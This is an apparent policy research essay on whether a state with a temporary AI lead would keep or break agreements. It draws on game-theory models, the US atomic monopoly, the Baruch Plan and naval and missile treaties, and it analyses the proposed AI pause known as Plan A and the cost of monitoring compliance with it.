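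Nuclear deterrence depends on the victim's ability to strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize that would justify a first strike as V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth at least 910 when π is 10 percent, but only about 12 when π is 90 percent.

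The paper argues that this protection has no equivalent in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that it could not retaliate. But that conclusion assumes complete domination, which is disputed. Followers that still had missile submarines could retaliate even if they had lost the AI race. Some analysts expect AI to find those submarines or to make missile defences nearly perfect. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. If he is right, a lead in AI would not remove a leader's strongest reason to avoid open war.

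The leader also has less reason to break a pause if its government believes it could lose control of its own AI.

The leader may also prefer a secure share to a gamble. Suppose it can keep half of some resource for certain or take a 60 percent chance of getting all of it. A government that cares only about the average outcome will gamble, but one that values the second half much less than the first may not. For example, if it values a share by its square root, the certain half is worth 0.71 and the gamble 0.60. This argument is quite strong when half is already more than a country could use for centuries, and weaker when the government fears that its rival would use the other half to threaten it.

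The desire to stay in power can lead a government to take bigger risks than are good for its country. In another of Powell's models, winning a war improves the rulers' chance of staying in power. Suppose a peaceful deal gives the country 0.6 and war gives it 0.56 on average. The rulers keep 90 percent of whatever the country gets if they stay in office and 10 percent if they don't. If they have a 50 percent chance of surviving the deal but an 80 percent chance of surviving a victory, they expect 0.30 from the deal and 0.41 from the war. They therefore choose war, even though the deal is better for the country on average.

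Finally, the followers can make the leader's decline less threatening. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its new strength, or give some of it away, to avoid a preventive attack. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A follower in AI could accept limits on its chips or on military uses of its models, and the leader could share some of its technology in return. The limits would have to be hard to reverse, because the leader would still feel threatened if the follower could remove them in a month.

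### Which conditions favour keeping or breaking an agreement?

| | Favours keeping | Favours breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' rise | Gradual or limited | Large and sudden |
| Gains from the breach | End when the followers catch up | Last after they catch up |
| Effect on the followers | They recover soon and remember | They fall permanently behind |
| Followers' response | Can come before the breach succeeds | Comes too late or never |
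| Cost of the breach | Risks nuclear war or loss of control of AI | Cheap and easy to deny |
| Terms after catch-up | Hard for the followers to rewrite | Open to the followers' demands |
| The rulers' position | Secure without a breach | Depends on a victory |

A more patient leader fears retaliation more if breaking an agreement would bring only temporary gains, but is more tempted to break it if the gains would be permanent. For a state with a lead of around seven months over a nuclear-armed rival, most conditions now favour keeping agreements. An intelligence explosion could change several of those conditions at once, because a few months might then be enough to make the lead permanent before anyone else could respond.

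## What happened to earlier technological leads and the agreements made under them?

In theory, a leader that expects to lose its advantage has reasons both to keep its agreements and to break them. The closest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which began in July 1945 and ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949. Some of the officials in charge expected from the start that the monopoly would be temporary, and this informed their views on how the United States should behave.

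### How long did officials expect the nuclear monopoly to last?

In April 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Harry Truman that no other nation could catch up for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose its unique position eventually (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). In September he sent Truman a second paper, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, in which he estimated that the Soviet Union would take between four and twenty years to catch up and called the American lead a "momentary superiority".

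Stimson thought that when the Soviets got the bomb mattered less than whether they would be willing partners once they had it. He proposed a direct bargain with Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use one in war without the others' consent. He conceded that this might help the Soviets get a bomb a little sooner. But he thought it riskier to negotiate with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would make the Soviets more suspicious and a later agreement less likely.

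His deputy and successor, Robert Patterson, agreed. In his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he wrote that the monopoly would last twenty years at most, and that this "should serve as the guide to our international policy". Patterson expected the United States to stay ahead in an arms race for some time, but he still wanted to prevent one. His position was very close to the argument that a temporary leader should seek agreements, and he took it while his country held the lead.

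Others expected the monopoly to last much longer. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, predicted twenty years, and Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the achievement. Truman, who had to decide on Stimson's bargain, may therefore not have accepted its premise.

The CIA's estimates were closer, but they became less accurate over time, as Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows:

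| Date of estimate | When the CIA expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just under four years after Stimson's September 1945 paper. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* notes that CIA analysts repeated mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet bomb in a paper they finished three days before Truman announced the test.

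The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own, but the Soviets were mining poorer ore in the Urals. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in eastern Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the amount implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme couldn't be that large.

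Forecasts that a chip shortage will hold China back also depend on the scarcity of a single input. Chips are easier to count than ore in the ground, so the same mistake may be less likely today. But the Soviet case is a good reason to check these forecasts against what Chinese laboratories produce.

### How much did espionage shorten the monopoly?

Steury adds that the CIA used the American project as its timetable for the Soviet one, which left out the benefits of coming second. The Soviets knew a bomb was possible, they could read what the Americans had published, and they had spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed them detailed information on the bomb's design. According to the Department of Energy, a second physicist there, Theodore Hall, independently gave them material on implosion (the method of setting off a plutonium bomb), which helped confirm what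 Fuchs had told them.

A speaker in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* says the Soviets would have built a bomb in any case, but that spying let them avoid the Americans' dead ends and finish much faster and more cheaply. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviets could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, so spying probably saved them around two years. On his estimate, the CIA's first forecast would have been right without the spies.

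### Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

The United States offered to give up its monopoly, though on stricter terms than Stimson had proposed. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes how a committee under Dean Acheson and a panel under David Lilienthal designed an international authority in March 1946. It would own or control the mines, materials and plants needed for atomic weapons worldwide. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they also proposed in their report that the authority do advanced research itself, because people who only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

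Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added automatic punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. He presented the plan in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries first ban atomic weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto.

The order of the steps mattered a great deal, because each proposal asked the other side to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviets would have to open their country to inspectors and hand over their programme. If the plan then collapsed, the Americans would still know how to build a bomb. Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building bombs. The United States was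 also sending its soldiers home at the time, while Soviet troops remained in central Europe.

The UN commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). But the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had effectively failed.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely and even agreed in November 1946 to propose inspections. It treats this mainly as a way to deny the Americans a political advantage. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

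The talks fit the earlier point that followers who expect to catch up have good reason to wait. They also show that a temporary leader can want an agreement and still insist on terms that protect its lead. According to the Department of Energy, American officials never considered major concessions. Those who agreed with Groves that the lead would last twenty years may have seen little need to make them.

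### Why didn't the United States attack while it had the only bombs?

Preventive war had some well-known supporters. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued after World War II for threatening the Soviet Union with force unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, when the Soviets still had very few bombs, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The White House disowned his speech. The Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

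The United States decided against a preventive war on the Soviet Union partly because of moral objections, but also because it lacked the means for a quick victory. According to declassified figures, it had 9 atomic weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 a group of officers led by General Hubert Harmon predicted that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The policy paper NSC 68 rejected preventive war in April 1950 partly for this reason, and partly because many Americans would have found it repugnant.

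The American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States had too few finished bombs to dominate the Soviet Union. Its restraint is therefore weaker evidence of what a leader would do if it could win easily. But the government could have built bombs much faster after 1945 if it had meant to use the monopoly before it ended. The historian Niall Ferguson regards American self-restraint as a striking feature of those years.

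Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present American lead in AI with the years from 1945 to 1949. He worries more about China, the follower, than about the leader. He argues that unless Xi Jinping has great faith in American restraint, China may consider acting first, most obviously by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's chip factories.

The United States was mostly cautious during its four-year atomic monopoly. It paid for Western Europe's recovery and formed NATO in April 1949. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the United States sent bombers to Britain of the type that had dropped the atomic bombs, but it supplied the city by air instead of fighting its way in. It spent more aggressively after the monopoly ended. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and NSC 68 called for a huge military build-up,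 which Burr attributes partly to the Soviet test.

### The promise to Britain

The United States broke one atomic agreement with an ally, Britain, while it had the atomic monopoly. In September 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both governments ended it. British scientists had contributed to the American project on this understanding. In August 1946, Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing the relevant information with any other country, including Britain.

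Most members of Congress didn't know they were voting to break an agreement, because Roosevelt and Churchill had kept it secret. They were worried about spies and wanted to keep what they thought of as an American secret. Expectations about how long the lead would last explain little of their vote. Still, the outcome is roughly what a realist would predict, because Britain had given the United States what it needed during the war and had few ways to punish it afterwards.

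Britain had a share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the United States needed. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans have most of that ore and released them from a wartime promise not to use the bomb without British consent, in return for limited technical information. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the following year the United States agreed to resume full nuclear cooperation. A follower with something the leader needed could therefore bargain a little while it was far behind, and it got a much better deal after it had caught up.

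### Is four years a typical time to catch up?

Scholars disagree on how easily states can copy each other's military technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses adoption capacity theory to argue that this depends on what the technology costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Technologies with commercial uses usually spread fast, because companies everywhere have reasons to copy them. In the nineteenth century, for example, railways soon covered Europe because merchants wanted to ship goods, so no state could keep a lead in them. Prussia still gained an advantage by being the first to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph effectively.

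Aircraft carriers spread much more slowly. Britain invented them in 1918 but at first used their planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed, because coordinating the ship, its planes and the rest of the fleet is very hard. So an inventor can lose its lead to a rival that makes better use of the invention, but some rivals can't use the technology even once they have it.

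In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons in general have become harder to copy since the early twentieth century, for two reasons. A state now needs highly specialised factories, laboratories and workers before it can use a foreign design. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, which means that engineers learn it by experience and can't fully write it down. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 by the 2010s. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only a small part of what the whole group knew.

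One example of easy imitation is HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its naval chief had obstructed research on turbines, one of the new ship's main features. Yet Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. Its industry could use what it already knew about steel and chemicals. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets' gunnery was about equally accurate, with 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hitting their targets.

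Gilli and Gilli use China's J-20, a rival to the American F-22 stealth fighter, as an example of how hard imitation can be. Chinese hackers stole some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China could examine a stealth plane that had crashed in Serbia. China also spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. Gilli and Gilli judged that after more than twenty years of work, the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and probably software. A J-20 was estimated to cost $100 million to $120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22, so copying had saved less than a third of the cost.

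The American navy had similar trouble reproducing a material it had made in the 1980s for its nuclear warheads. The work took about ten years and more than $90 million, because the navy had kept few records and most of the people who had made the material were gone.

The comparison between the battleship and the fighter is open to criticism. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that the article says little about the arms trade, through which states can buy advanced weapons instead of copying them, and that governments impose export controls because technical barriers alone are not high enough. Two cases also can't show how hard it is to copy weapons in general. Part of the evidence is out of date because China now builds J-20s in large numbers with Chinese engines. This supports the claim that catching up took a long time but also shows that the difficulty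 was temporary.

The times in these cases differ enormously:

| Technology | Leader and follower | Time the follower needed |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship like HMS Dreadnought | Britain and Germany | 3 to 5 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States and Soviet Union | 4 years |
| Stealth fighter | United States and China | More than 20 years, and still behind in 2019 |
| Aircraft carriers in combat | United States and Soviet Union | Decades, without success |
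| Best AI model | United States and China | 7 months on average from 2023 to 2025 |

AI models resemble Horowitz's railways in that companies develop them for profit, publish some of their methods and sell access around the world. A stolen model is also more useful than a stolen aircraft design, because running a finished model takes much less tacit knowledge than building a fighter from plans.

Advanced chips are more like the J-20's engines, because they depend on extremely precise machines and on workers with years of experience. Horowitz, writing about AI that does one narrow task, expected that running a trained system would take much less computing power than training it. This is true of a single copy, but not of a large AI workforce. Models could therefore spread quickly while the capacity to run them at scale spreads slowly.

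Horowitz expected leads in military AI to be short if armed forces mainly adapt commercial systems, and longer if the most important uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, have no civilian equivalent. Gilli and Gilli expected integrating AI into weapons to require years of trial and error. Horowitz also doubted that any country would get far enough ahead in artificial general intelligence to consolidate its lead before others caught up.

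Cheap weapons may also be enough to threaten a leader's advanced ones. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, a discussion with the Gillis about their article, Gady (2019) pointed out that a long-range anti-ship missile costs between a few hundred thousand and a little over a million dollars, while the newest American aircraft carrier cost over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepted that such weapons are often much cheaper than their targets, but noted that China was also building its own carriers and fighters, which suggests that its leaders don't think missiles are enough.

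### Do leading states bind themselves before they decline?

Ikenberry argues that rules can insure a leading state against its own decline. His main evidence is three settlements after major wars. In 1815, Britain and its allies agreed to consult each other on threats to the peace and to respect a common territorial settlement. In 1919, Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations. After 1945, the United States helped create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO. Ikenberry thinks the commitments after 1945 went furthest because the United States was unusually strong and its main partners were also democracies.

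These cases support his view that leading states sometimes accept limits, but they are weaker evidence that states do so because they expect to decline. Britain's lead in industry and at sea grew for decades after 1815. In 1919 the United States was still rising, and its Senate kept it out of the League. The 1945 case fits this explanation best, since American officials could expect Europe and Japan to recover.

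The political scientist Randall Schweller criticised the argument in a 2001 review essay. He doubted that institutions can restrain a state strong enough to ignore them, and he thought the Soviet threat explained Western cooperation after 1945 better than any wish to prepare for decline. If the United States needed allies against Moscow, it had an immediate reason to treat them well.

The events of 1971 give some support to his first objection. Under monetary rules the United States had helped write, foreign governments could exchange dollars for American gold. By then they held far more dollars than the United States could cover, and Richard Nixon suspended the exchange without consulting them. The United States had declined relative to Europe and Japan, and it broke one of the order's central promises when that promise became too expensive to keep. But it kept the promises that still served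 its interests, staying in NATO and the main trade agreement.

A broader study gives a more reassuring picture of decline. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline*, examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell at least one place in the ranking of the largest economies and stayed there for five years or more. They wanted to know how often such states retrenched, meaning that they cut their military spending and foreign commitments to match their means. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, the two researchers' own summary, gives these results:

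- Between 11 and 15 of the 18 states retrenched. The range reflects unclear cases.
- War broke out close to the change in rank in between one and four cases.
- Declining states were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.
- Six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their rank, and none of the others did.

MacDonald and Parent's result on war is strong evidence against the idea that decline usually makes states attack. It can still be compatible with A.J.P. Taylor's claim that the great-power wars from 1848 to 1918 all began as preventive wars, because most wars could be preventive even if most declining states stay at peace. Taylor studied the causes of wars that happened, whereas MacDonald and Parent studied declining states and counted how many went to war.

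The last result is much weaker. If 15 of the 18 states retrenched, only three didn't, and six recoveries distributed at random among the 18 would exclude all three about 27 percent of the time.

The study also doesn't measure whether states kept their agreements. Retrenchment can include abandoning promises to defend other countries, so a state could count as a success while breaking its word to a weaker ally. Rapidly declining powers did sign more new alliances, though, averaging 3.6 in five years compared with 1.75 for all great powers. Losing economic rank also differs from losing a technological lead, because a state that sees a rival overtaking its economy over twenty years has time to adjust, while an AI leader with a seven-month lead may not.

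### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 Britain still had the world's strongest battle fleet but had reason to think it would soon lose first place. The United States had begun a building programme in 1916 that could give it an equal or better fleet within a few years. Britain owed the Americans large war debts and could not afford to outbuild them. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all sides scrap ships and stop building new ones.

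The treaty of February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With some exceptions, the five states agreed to build no new ships of these types for ten years. Britain, the United States and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

Britain's decision to sign the treaty fits the insurance argument quite well. Britain gave up a first place it expected to lose and got a rule that kept the United States from overtaking it. But the need to save money after the war could explain the decision by itself, even if British leaders had been sure of staying ahead. They also valued good relations with Washington.

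The American decision is harder to explain by expected decline, because the United States was the state most likely to win a naval race. Its problem was political, since the Senate had voted 74 to 0 in May 1921 for talks on reducing naval spending, and Congress seemed unlikely to pay for the whole programme. Hughes therefore traded away ships that the country might never have finished, in return for real limits on Britain and Japan. He was also helped by American codebreakers, who read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators and knew that Japan would accept a smaller share than it was asking for.

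The two strongest navies kept the treaty's main limits until it expired at the end of 1936, although all sides competed in cruisers, whose numbers it didn't restrict. The navy of Japan, the follower, had resented its lower limit from the beginning, and in December 1934 the Japanese government gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. So the agreement lasted while cost and rough equality gave the leaders reasons to keep it, and ended when a dissatisfied follower thought it could do better without limits.

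### The withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, when their nuclear forces were roughly equal. It limited each side's defences against long-range missiles to two sites, later reduced to one, so that neither could expect to escape retaliation after a first strike. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The withdrawal complied with the treaty, which allowed either side to leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

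By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and at market exchange rates Russia's economy was about a thirtieth the size of the American one. Bush's officials didn't expect Russia to catch up soon, and they wanted to stay ahead of everyone else too. Their 2002 National Security Strategy set the goal of forces strong enough to dissuade rivals from trying to match American power. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a leader behaves when it expects rivals to catch up, but it does suggest what can happen when a leader thinks its advantage will last.

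Bush gave a different reason, the danger of missiles from states such as North Korea. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and in 1999 Congress made it national policy to build a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Many Republicans had also disliked the treaty for years. These reasons explain why the government wanted to leave, and Russia's weakness helps explain why it felt free to. Ronald Reagan also wanted large missile defences in the 1980s, but he stayed in the treaty while the Soviet Union was still strong and Congress opposed a looser reading of the text.

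Russia's first response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was mild. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but in May 2002 he signed a new treaty with Bush to reduce nuclear warheads. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences, and said that Russia had developed them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty.

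That announcement came 16 years after the withdrawal and nine years after Bush left office. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, harm 16 years away would have counted in 2002 for less than a fifth as much as the same harm felt immediately.

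## Which agreements could outlast a temporary AI lead?

A proposed pause in AI development would require the leader to stop the work that keeps it ahead and to accept its rival's inspectors in its data centres for the years the pause lasts. The rule against appropriating resources in space, in force since 1967, requires the leader to give up almost nothing until its machines can reach those resources, when it would suddenly have to give up a great deal.

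### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for a pause, Plan A, in July 2026. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the accompanying scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, the plan's first author, wants the final stretch of AI development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

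The scenario goes roughly as follows:

1. In 2029 the two countries agree not to race to superintelligence. They declare their computing power and temporarily stop training new models.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
3. In the early 2030s training resumes under a ceiling on AI capability, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies have to publish their algorithms.
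4. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts and use those AI systems to work on safety.
5. In 2040, if they trust the systems by then, they restart.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the project expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The project calculates that a state hiding the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with them.

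Plan A has an end date partly because its authors don't expect any such deal to last, and would rather use the time it provides than let it end with nothing gained. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them on the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and collapsed after thirty years.

Plan A argues that China would sign because it is losing. In the scenario, America's lead is growing, so an enforced tie is a good result for Beijing. A follower that expected to catch up soon would have less reason to sign. Plan A's terms would also remove most of the American lead, which raises the question of why Washington would agree.

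### What would deter a secret advance?

Gan tests agreements like Plan A with a game in which a leader and a follower can each pause or secretly keep developing AI. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over the outcome is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one side's secret development succeeds. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one keeps developing AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

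| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and succeeds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Monitoring can change the result if a country that discovers a breach can restart its own programme in time. The time it has to do so is the response window, w. Suppose monitoring would produce m findings a month about a country that was cheating:

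1. The chance that a cheat escapes detection during the window is e^(−mw).
2. A cheat that escapes gets 3.2. One that is caught gets 1.0, because the other country restarts and both race.
3. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)), which works out as mw ≥ 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.
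5. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

In Gan's main example the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. If the follower cheats, the leader has those 12 months to respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a follower that starts cheating later has more of them to use. The models stay frozen and the gap between them stays the same, yet the follower could close it faster and faster:

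| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

After month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. From then on, inspectors could still deter a breach, but the two governments would rather race than pay them enough to do it.

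Even while the agreement holds, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breach catches only 32 percent of cheats within the window. That makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three. If the countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start of the pause, they would still catch only 49 percent of cheats. A 90 percent chance of catching a cheat would cost more than three times that gain. Governments that fear being dominated might insist on a chance closer to 90 percent, and would then refuse to sign.

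### How the terms change the date

Gan varies the example to see what makes cooperation last longer:

| Change | Catch-up time needed | Last month at which both would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
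| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 6.89 months | 10.9 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal compute | 6.89 months | Never |

The pause is due to end after 36 months, when the leader would restart. The game ends at month 31.8 because a follower that started cheating later would not reach the leader's level before then.

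Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, so both countries have more to lose if the agreement fails. Cheaper monitoring helps even more, and governments could work on it before reaching any agreement. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises.

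These dates depend heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The dates also depend on the game's risks being milder than those in Gan's separate simulation of AI development, where racing leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. If the game used that figure, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to restart it after catching a cheat, so its threat to do so would not be credible. Cooperation would then be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race more survivable. With a much lower risk, cooperation would be worth so little that it would fail almost immediately unless monitoring were cheaper.

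The example is also weak evidence about whether the leader would cheat, because Gan calculates the follower's catch-up time but sets the follower's window for responding to the leader at 12 months. If that window also shrank as compute grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress gave the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Finally, the game counts overtaking the frozen leader as a victory. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. In this scenario, cheating gives the follower a decisive gain only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance as a chance to attack or sabotage the other side.

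### Would the clock run out on Plan A?

Plan A's pause is due to last five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but its terms are different. In the example, compute grows about ninefold before cooperation fails. The AI Futures Project expects much slower growth from 2034 to 2040, between about 26 and 100 percent a year. At a rate in the middle of that range, compute would take almost five years to grow ninefold. The comparison is rough, because Gan's pause also begins with less capable AI, but it suggests that limiting chip production could make cooperation last years longer.

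A limit on the growth of robot and computer production would be difficult to agree on. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a post on LessWrong, describes a scenario in which countries cap the growth of their combined production at fourfold a year in the early 2030s, and calls this the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, which shortens the window. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80 percent to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 percent to 20 percent. Because every algorithm would be public, China would have little left to catch up on. In Gan's game, two equal countries can sustain a pause only if a country that cheats needs a lead of about seven months or more to win. If it needs a 12-month lead, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

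Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought post, thinks the window could be far shorter than that because the stock of chips is growing. Compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors would have to detect a breach within hours or days, but the cheapest adequate monitoring at the start of Gan's example takes an average of 31 months to produce a finding.

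The AI Futures Project proposes an agreement called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres.

Davidson doubts that a country would carry out a threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own in return, whereas it could keep them by joining the race. To stop the Americans rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The threat in Gan's game, to restart a programme after a breach, is much easier to believe because restarting leaves a country better off than waiting, though it is useless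 if the other side can finish in a day.

Davidson leans towards reversing the plan, by banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model, this would prevent the follower from using a growing stock of chips to catch up faster. Governments could also change course more easily, because they can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had built. The main drawbacks are that software is harder to keep away from secret projects and that larger models with readable reasoning may be easier to control than smaller ones without it.

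In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a stricter agreement that would halt dangerous research and cap the size of training runs. They believe it would work technically if countries adopted it today, but concede that new AI methods could weaken it. The limits would then have to tighten as AI improved, or they would become outdated, like the fixed inspection schedule in Gan's example.

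### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (printed in United Nations 2002) bars states from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, through claims of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government can't avoid the rule by letting a private company make the claim.

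It is less clear whether the rule covers mining. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they extract from an asteroid, on the theory that owning the ore isn't the same as owning the asteroid. A leader could therefore take most of what makes an asteroid valuable and deny that it had broken the treaty. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, the stricter Moon Agreement of 1979 had 17 parties left after Saudi Arabia withdrew, none of them a major space power.

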